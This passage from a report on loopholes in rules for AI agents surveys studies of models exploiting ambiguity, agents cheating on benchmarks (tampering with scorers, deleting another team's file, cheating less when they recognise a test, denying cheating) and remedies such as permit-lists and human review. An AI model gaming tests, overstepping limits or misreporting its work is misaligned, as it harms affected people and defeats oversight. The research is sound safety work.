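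A card game with the same kind of rule avoids this problem, because the larger models almost always recognised that the opponent wanted them to score fewer points. The commercial models still tended to choose the reading that gave them more points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most often, though far from every time. In one example, it first reached the ordinary reading in its written reasoning, worth 10 points, then looked for a reading worth 90 and adopted it. Such written reasoning is not always an accurate account of how a model reached its answer. When the wording left no choice, the commercial models followed the rule in 93% to almost 100% of cases, even though this lowered their score. One would expect this pattern if the models were using loopholes rather than openly breaking the rule.

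Choi and colleagues also used 36 short stories from research on people. In one, somebody tells a worker to put "some paper" in the printer, and the worker can fill it, add a single sheet or refuse. People's use of loopholes depends on whether the request comes from a boss, an equal or a subordinate. Choi and colleagues found no consistent effect of this relationship on the models' choices.

The main weakness of the study is that the experimenters supplied the goal. A model told to keep as many rings as possible may give away only one because it is obeying that instruction. The results therefore show that models can use an ambiguity to pursue a given goal, but not that they look for ambiguities unprompted. Several models trained to reason at length did not exploit the loopholes. All the models are now old, and each trial was a single exchange in which the model never faced a complaint.

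### When the policy is to blame

Ambiguity can also make agents look worse than they are. Benchmarks for customer-service agents give the agent a written policy and compare its actions with one expected answer. If the policy allows two readings, an agent fails when its reading doesn't match the expected answer. Cao (2026) audited one such benchmark, τ²-bench, in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*. It has 50 airline tasks and 114 shop tasks.

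The audit had two stages. Cao first examined each clause of the policies, without looking at any agent's behaviour, and checked whether it covered the situation, dealt with edge cases, combined clearly with other clauses and relied on unstated assumptions. Cao then looked at tasks that agents had failed. A task counted as affected if the agent had relied on a particular clause, the clause was ambiguous or silent, and a competent person could have defended the same decision. The classification has five types:

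| Type | Example from the airline's policy |
|---|---|
| The policy does not cover the situation | If an agent may not change a ticket, may it cancel the ticket and book another? |
| A clause omits an edge case | Can a passenger who keeps a delayed booking get compensation? |
| Two clear clauses contradict each other | None confirmed |
| A clause relies on an undefined idea | From what moment do the "last 24 hours" run? |
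| Nobody says whether two permitted steps may be combined | May an agent upgrade a ticket and then change its flights? |

Cao calls all of these "policy loopholes", but most are ambiguities in this report's terms, because an agent need not gain anything from them. The upgrade is closer to a real loophole. The airline forbids changing the flights on its cheapest tickets but lets passengers upgrade them. An agent that upgrades a ticket so that the ban no longer applies is doing something similar to norm avoidance, although it does so for the customer. The benchmark is inconsistent about whether the agent should do this. In one task, the expected answer is to upgrade and then change the flights, while in another it is to refuse.

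The audit found 17 such gaps, 15 of them in the airline's policy. They affected seven of the 50 airline tasks and none of the shop's. The shop's software closed the gaps in the shop's policy by rejecting further changes to an order that an agent had already modified. The airline's software left several important conditions for the agent to check. Cao had only two businesses to compare, so could not separate the effect of the software from the effect of the airline's more complicated policy.

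Cao counts affected tasks rather than individual errors, but the published results allow an estimate of the errors. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each tried every task four times. Together they failed 305 of 600 airline runs, and 53 of those failures were on the seven affected tasks. At least seven of the 53 ended because of technical errors or missing data, so the policy can account for at most 46 of the apparent agent errors, or about 15% of all failures.

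An agent can lose marks for a defensible reading of a policy, as one of GPT-5's failures shows. The airline's policy says that an agent may compensate a delayed passenger "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". GPT-5 took this to mean that it had to change the booking first, so it changed the flights and then issued a certificate for $150. The amount was correct, but GPT-5 failed because the expected answer did not change the flights.

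Cao decided which readings were defensible, which is a matter of judgement, but later revisions to the benchmark give these decisions some independent support. The maintainers revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven affected tasks. If the two selections were unrelated, this would happen 1.6% of the time.

### How often agents cheat on tasks

The most recent public comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat while completing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports further results from it:

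| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, but small differences may be due to chance. For example, the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

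The rates also depend heavily on the test. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tie at 4.1% in Gray Swan's results, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found average cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on another benchmark, which is still in development. In one scenario, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but this fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. These are tentative results from a few days' work, but they suggest that a model that recognises a test may cheat less in it than it would elsewhere.

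According to Faisal, Gray Swan counts three kinds of behavior as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should not cross. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

Reaching a goal in a way that undermines it closely resembles exploiting a loophole in a moral rule. An agent that frees up space by deleting a colleague's work has completed the task as literally stated but defeated its purpose, as a robot does when it follows R1 and leaves the user without lunch. Crossing a known boundary, by contrast, is an open violation that a formal rule could forbid and a monitor could detect. The overall rate counts both kinds of behavior, so it doesn't measure how often an agent would obey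 a moral rule to the letter while defeating its purpose.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and had all 1,518 runs audited. Models cheated, for example, by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the testing system's files. The cheating rate was 33.0% when the instructions did not forbid cheating, and 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

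Much of the original cheating therefore seems to have happened because nobody had forbidden it, although the threat of failure may explain part of the drop. Under the strictest instructions, most of the remaining cheating openly broke the rules. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning than before. The methods also shifted from searching the web to probing the testing system. The models may have been looking for something the instructions had failed to mention, but the rates alone cannot establish this.

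Much of this conduct is unlikely to be honest error. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. A false denial is some evidence that a model recognised its conduct as cheating, but the model might also just be bad at describing what it did.

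Studies of cheating usually rely on people or language models to decide which runs involved cheating, and both make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits in programming tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count more reliable, but only for the planted exploits. The insufficiency test for rule sets has the same limitation.

### Moral rules are almost untested

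Few experiments have given a capable agent a formal moral rule and a reason to get around it. Alcaraz's taxi learned to wait until evening so it could speed legally, but it was a simple program on a small grid. The tests of Agent-C used capable language models and formal policies, but the models had no reward that conflicted with the policies.

The experiments on ambiguous requests also differ from the case of a formal rule, because a formal language removes the double meaning of "some" and makes the grouping of "and" and "or" explicit. An agent could not exploit those ambiguities. The remaining gaps come from unlisted cases, thresholds and proxies. To find them, an agent has to work out what the rules omit, which may be harder than noticing an ambiguous word.

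Models might also treat moral rules differently from rules about rings and card games. Choi and colleagues deliberately left out high-stakes requests, such as one for "some medical care", because safety training could change how models respond to them. A model that takes every possible point in a card game might never leave an injured person on the floor for a higher score. But the agent that deleted another team's file harmed other people while doing an ordinary task.

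A direct test would not be difficult to build. Researchers could put a current model in charge of a simulated care robot, give it R1, and reward it for time spent playing games in one version and for meals eaten on time in another. If the robot started games just before lunch only in the first version, neither honest error nor ambiguity would explain the difference. A monitor for R1 would report no violation in either version.

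## Ways to narrow the gaps, and what each costs

A robot that starts a card game just before lunch breaks no rule, so a better monitor would not catch it. Closing this loophole means changing the rules, the way people apply them, or the robot. Alcaraz's method of training agents not to create their own exceptions deals with it, but many other loopholes involve no exception. Other remedies cover more kinds of loophole, but all have drawbacks.

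### Permitting only what is listed

A ban covers only what its writer thought of. A longer rule set for the same care robot, in the *Real-world Use Cases Normative Requirements Repository*, contains this one:

```
when UserUnpredictable then not GiveUserDangerousObjects
```

Someone has to program which objects count as dangerous. If they list knives, scissors and matches, the robot may still hand a confused user a kettle of boiling water. A *permit-list* reverses the default, so that the robot may hand over only the objects on the list:

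```
when UserUnpredictable
then not GiveUserUnlistedObject within 30 minutes
```

The published rule has no time limit, so the 30 minutes is invented. Suppose the list contains a cup, a blanket, a book and the telephone.

| Object | Ban on listed objects | Permit-list | What a carer would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen knife | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Kettle of boiling water | Hand over | Refuse | Refuse |
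| Blanket | Hand over | Hand over | Hand over |
| Asthma inhaler | Hand over | Refuse | Hand over |

The permit-list excludes every dangerous object, including ones nobody has invented yet, but it also denies the user an inhaler. Users complain about refusals, so the team should quickly learn to add the inhaler, the hearing aid and the reading glasses, whereas a gap in a ban may stay hidden until somebody gets hurt. But a user who is struggling to breathe could be harmed before the inhaler is added.

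Calinescu and colleagues run into the same problem when they describe how to implement R3'. That rule bans the emergency call only if the user is responsive and does not assent, and only for one minute. Their guardrail instead prevents the call unless the user assents or something more urgent, such as a smoke alarm, takes priority. This stops a robot from waiting 61 seconds and then calling against the user's wishes. However, an unconscious person cannot assent, so the guardrail blocks a call that R3' requires and brings back the fault that R3' repaired. Permitting calls for unresponsive users would fix this, though the guardrail would still block the call for a stroke patient who reacts to the robot but cannot speak.

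Permit-lists also check acts one at a time. Any sensible list would let the robot start a game and postpone a reminder, so it would allow the loophole that combines them. A permit-list also doesn't require the robot to do anything, so a robot that ignores a user who has collapsed in an armchair still complies.

### Searching for loopholes before use

The insufficiency test finds only harms that a team has listed. A search guided by a goal can find harms without such a list. For example, a designer could use a solver to find the daily schedule that earns the care robot the most points while following every rule. The result might be a day of uninterrupted card games with every meal notice postponed, and anyone who read the schedule would see the problem.

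Tax law suits this method because the goal is an amount of money. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, tried it on the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", a scheme that companies used from roughly 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax. They encoded some tax and company laws in a domain-specific language. Their program starts with an American company that owns a patent. The company can set up subsidiaries and license or transfer the patent, and the program calculates the after-tax profit for each sequence of steps.

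The plans being compared all earned the same revenue in the same four countries, so their profits should have been nearly equal. Instead, the profits fell into distinct levels, and the most profitable group of plans used two Dutch provisions about five times as often as any other group. A second program searched for what the most profitable plans had in common and found the core of the scheme, in which an Irish company managed from Bermuda licenses the patent to a Dutch company, which licenses it to the other companies.

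The search depended on people first formalising the law, a step that Fratrič and colleagues call the main bottleneck. They also chose laws that the known scheme uses, so the experiment does not show that the program would find an unknown scheme. Banning the pattern it found would also affect innocent companies, because about 17% of the plans that matched the pattern did not count as avoidance. The pattern matched about 67% of all the plans that counted as avoidance. (The paper labels these rates differently, but its other figures fit only if "sensitivity" and "specificity" are swapped.) Fratrič and colleagues recommend restricting only the most severe schemes.

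A search for gaps can also lead to remedies that don't ban any tactics. *LegalSim* (2025) simulates legal proceedings to find tactics that are lawful but harmful, such as imposing heavy costs and delays on an opponent. It suggests adding some randomness to scheduling and making parties pay more when their steps impose a disproportionate burden. Such changes can remove the incentive to exploit a gap even if nobody has managed to define it.

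*Shelter Check* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2022) proposed software that would read the law in ordinary English. Before a judge issued an opinion, a clerk would upload the draft, and the software would check whether the opinion could combine with existing law to create a new way to avoid tax. Congress and the tax authorities could check their drafts the same way.

One of their examples shows why people miss such combinations. In 1974 the US tax authority ruled that a company that pays for another company's shares with its own has a cost of zero for tax purposes. This looked bad for taxpayers because a lower cost means a larger taxable gain on a later sale. Years later, the accounting firm PwC found a way for clients to benefit from the ruling. American companies had cash in foreign subsidiaries and would owe tax, based on the property's cost, if a subsidiary spent it on American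 property. PwC's clients had the subsidiary give its own shares and the cash to a new American company in return for that company's shares. They then argued that the new company's shares had cost nothing, so no tax was due. The authority revoked the ruling in 2006.

Checking a draft takes far less computation than checking all existing law. If there are 100,000 legal texts and each scheme combines two of them, a new text requires 100,000 comparisons, while checking every existing pair requires almost five billion. Large accounting firms can afford the full search more easily than academics or the tax authority can, and they would use any schemes they found. Blair-Stanek and colleagues therefore want taxpayers to report any strategy that they or their advisers find with AI tools unavailable to the public.

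Language models can now do part of this work. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, gave two models from 2024 the background to 36 known tax schemes and asked for complete strategies. Of the 72 answers, 18 would have worked, and one of those appeared to be entirely new. When the researchers altered each scheme so that it could not work, three stronger models still called between 12 and 20 of the 36 viable. Current models are much better, but a person still has to confirm what they find. Each of the 36 known schemes took a tax lawyer at least nine hours to reconstruct and verify, and many such lawyers charge over $1,000 an hour.

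Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether a search would have found loopholes that regulators closed only after people had used them. They removed the amendments from 32 real regulations. A language model then proposed strategies, a simulator scored them, and training reinforced the ones with high scores. Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, but it rediscovered 61% of those the amendments had closed. In a simulation of airline tickets, a single strategy exploited nine of the ten loopholes, including booking a cheaper flight to somewhere further away and getting off at the connection.

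Without any training, the model found 54% of the loopholes in the same number of attempts, so the training added less than the headline figure suggests. The loopholes were also public knowledge, and the model may have read about them. Finding half of the loopholes before a rule takes effect would still be valuable, provided that experts check the results and honest drafters search first.

### Adding a purpose clause

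Legislators can also write a clause against loopholes in general. Many countries' tax laws contain a *general anti-avoidance rule*. Under the European Union's directive of 2016, the authorities must ignore an arrangement for corporate tax if

- obtaining a tax advantage was one of its main purposes,
- the advantage defeats the object or purpose of the tax law, and
- the arrangement is not genuine, meaning that it has no valid commercial reason that reflects economic reality.

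Evelyn Gregory's six-day company would meet all three conditions, so the authorities would have to ignore it. The US Supreme Court had no such clause when it ruled against her, and American courts still ask whether a transaction's substance matches its form.

Nobody can be sure in advance how a court will rule. In the *Summa Holdings* case, the owners of an exporting business combined two tax breaks. Congress had exempted certain export companies from tax on their commissions and had created retirement accounts whose growth is tax-free. The owners had their retirement accounts own an export company, so the commissions went into the accounts untaxed. The tax authority argued that the payments were really something else, but the court allowed the arrangement because Congress had explicitly enacted both provisions. Blair-Stanek and colleagues distinguish legitimate planning from avoidance by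 whether the authority would win in court, which a taxpayer finds out only after acting.

For the care robot, the clause might read, "Do not make a rule inapplicable, or bring about an exception to it, if a main purpose is to avoid what the rule requires." This covers the card game, the window opened to keep smoke away from the detector, and the message that gets the user's tablet to start the game. It doesn't cover the collapse in the armchair, because the robot did nothing to escape R3'.

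A monitor cannot determine the robot's purpose from a trace, but an inspector could adapt the test of genuineness and ask whether the robot would have started the game if no meal had been due. If it starts a game in the half hour before lunch on 80% of days, but in any other given half hour on only 10%, the meal is probably the reason. This comparison needs weeks of records, and the pattern may have another explanation, such as the user liking a game before lunch.

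### When a standard is worth its price

A purpose clause is a standard, so it costs little to write and a lot to apply. By the reasoning of Kaplow (1992) in *Rules Versus Standards*, a rule is the cheaper option if the number of cases *n* is large enough:

*n* > (cost of drafting the rule − cost of drafting the standard) ÷ (cost of applying the standard once − cost of applying the rule once)

Suppose a detailed rule costs €50,000 to draft and one cent to apply, while a standard costs €5,000 to draft and €100 each time a person applies it. The rule is cheaper overall after about 450 cases. If a language model can apply the standard for ten cents, the rule becomes cheaper only after 500,000 cases. If the model's judgements are good enough, standards become affordable for much more conduct.

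Loopholes make rules more expensive than this suggests. If agents exploit a loophole in the rule in one case out of a thousand and each exploit does €500 of damage, the rule costs an extra 50 cents per case. The language model's standard is then cheaper at any volume, unless its mistakes, or people who manipulate it, do comparable damage.

Kaplow also considers what people know before they act. When they can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content a court supplies later. A designer who has to program a robot's behaviour in advance is in the same position. Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and detailed law. Critics often compare a crude rule with a subtle standard, but a standard can also be crude, and a rule can have many exceptions. Part of what people dislike about rules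 is therefore the effort of writing detailed ones.

### Amending after each incident

Rule writers can also wait for a loophole to appear and then close it. Krentsel and colleagues recommend making this part of software development, using evidence from actual use to change the requirements, assumptions or tests. This is technically possible for a care robot, since the system that De Sanctis and colleagues built accepts new rules while the robot is running.

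Amending a rule works well when the harm is slow, repeated and reversible. Suppose the robot delays lunch three times a week, the family notices after two weeks, and the maker needs another week to change the rule. By then the user has had nine late lunches, which is unpleasant but not a disaster. Each late lunch gave somebody a chance to notice the pattern.

Now suppose the gap in R3', which lets a robot leave a user who refuses help and later loses consciousness, causes harm once in 5,000 years of robot use. A maker with 500 robots would see a case about once a decade. It would learn almost nothing from the years without an incident, and the first incident might be a death. If the harm were grave but common, the maker would learn of it sooner, but only after people had suffered it. The searches and tests for grave harms therefore have to come before use, even if they are expensive.

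An amendment can also move the problem instead of ending it. Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting tax evasion*, simulated tax schemes and audit policies that evolve in response to each other, and the two kept oscillating. *Tax-evading corporations, watch out*, an MIT CSAIL article about the work, compares real tax enforcement to a game of Whack-a-Mole. Hemberg and colleagues see the simulation as an early warning system because it can suggest which scheme will come next if the authorities change their audits.

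Liu and colleagues found much the same with language models. Their system patched the rules whenever the model exploited them. They ran five of the simulated regulations for 100 rounds, and new loopholes were still accumulating at the end. Many patches addressed an exploit's wording but not its mechanism, so the model reworded the exploit. Larger penalties did not help much either. With penalties 20 times as large, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of them.

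American drug law shows the same pattern over decades. Makers of brand-name drugs profit from every month that a cheaper copy stays off the market, and each reform has addressed one method of delay without removing that profit. Companies could delay approval of a copy by 30 months by suing over patents, and some obtained several delays in a row until Congress limited them to one in 2003. Companies also paid competitors to stay out of the market, and in 2013 the Supreme Court held that competition law applies to such deals. Bills to stop companies from switching patients to a slightly altered drug before the copy arrives are still awaiting a vote.

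In the card game, the points the robot earns for games are a mechanism of this kind. The maker would do better to stop rewarding playing time than to ban games before lunch, then messages to the tablet, then whatever the robot tries next. But the maker would then have to find a reward without a loophole.

### Referring doubtful cases to a person

Some of the rehabilitation robot's rules require it to call a nurse, for example when exercise has caused a physical problem. A rule writer can do something similar wherever a term like "occupied" or "humiliating" is hard to define, by having the program decide the clear cases and refer the rest to a person.

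Referring even a small share of decisions to people takes a lot of their time. If each of 500 robots makes 200 decisions a day and refers 1% of them to a person, there are 1,000 referrals a day. At three minutes each, they take 50 hours, or more than six eight-hour shifts. Halving the referrals would save about three shifts but leave more doubtful cases to the program. People who approve hundreds of similar requests also tend to stop reading them carefully.

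Delay can matter more than the cost of staff. R3' gives the robot four minutes to call for help, so a nurse who answers after five is too late. For every referral, the designers therefore have to choose in advance what the robot does if nobody answers in time. In a possible emergency, they would probably have it call for help.

Replacing the person with a second AI system saves money but gives weaker protection. Krentsel and colleagues point out that more reviewing agents cannot remove the risk if they all work from the same incomplete requirements. When Liu and colleagues asked the model to review its own strategies, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes. Krentsel and colleagues expect human judgement to become one of the main bottlenecks in software development as AI makes code cheap to write, and they want people to keep authority over high-stakes decisions.

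Referral also misses loopholes that do not look doubtful. The user is plainly occupied during a card game, so the robot has no reason to ask anyone about R1. Spot checks help. If one robot in 20 uses the trick every day, an inspector who checks one random day from each of 100 robots has a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. The inspector has to review the user's whole day, because the R1 entries will show no violation.

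### Trained judgement and a few firm rules

Leading AI companies now rely less on detailed rules. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) presents a document used to train Claude models, which replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why a model should act in certain ways. Anthropic accepts that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify, and make a model harder to manipulate. But rules do not cover every situation, and following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. Anthropic also worries that a narrow rule can teach a model more than intended. A model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this does not serve the person, might learn to put protecting itself ahead of the person's needs.

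The constitution keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. When Claude's aims conflict, it should generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. This is a sensible precaution for a company that relies on a model's judgement without being sure it is good.

OpenAI made a similar change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), organising its guidance around five values and retiring much of its detailed advice on style. Under the new guidance, its models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries and subject to human oversight, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value. OpenAI says more capable models need judgement in situations that instructions don't cover. It is also exploring ways to teach models why the principles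 matter.

If this works, it deals with every kind of loophole, because the model pursues the rule's purpose instead of looking for gaps in its wording. A robot whose goal was for its user to eat lunch would not start the card game. It is uncertain whether training can produce such a robot. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it an open question whether AI agents can come to treat law as binding on them, rather than merely doing what it requires. An agent could also game any test meant to tell the two apart.

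Explicit rules tell people what to expect from a robot and make its behaviour easier to check. Before the care robot enters the house, its user can read R2 and know that the robot must call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Afterwards, an inspector needs only two time stamps to check whether it did. To check whether the robot showed "care", the inspector would have to reconstruct the situation and judge it, and two inspectors might disagree.

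People also need to be able to contest a decision. Schneier and Penney (2023), in *AI and Microdirectives*, ask how a defendant could cross-examine a computer. Courts have found serious flaws in breathalysers, yet defendants struggle to get access to the devices or their code. An AI system that interprets the law by its own judgement would be harder still to examine. A daughter whose mother's lunch is delayed because of R1 can point to the exception for occupied users and demand a limit on it. If the delay came from a model's judgement instead, she could ask the model for its reasons but would have no way of knowing whether they were the real ones.

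Explicit rules offer this protection only while people can read them. Schneier and Penney also fear a future in which computers issue so many precise instructions that nobody can find or understand the law that applies to them. Closing every loophole with another exception makes a team's rules harder to follow in the same way, which is a reason to keep firm rules for the few situations, such as a smoke alarm, where a single line is enough.
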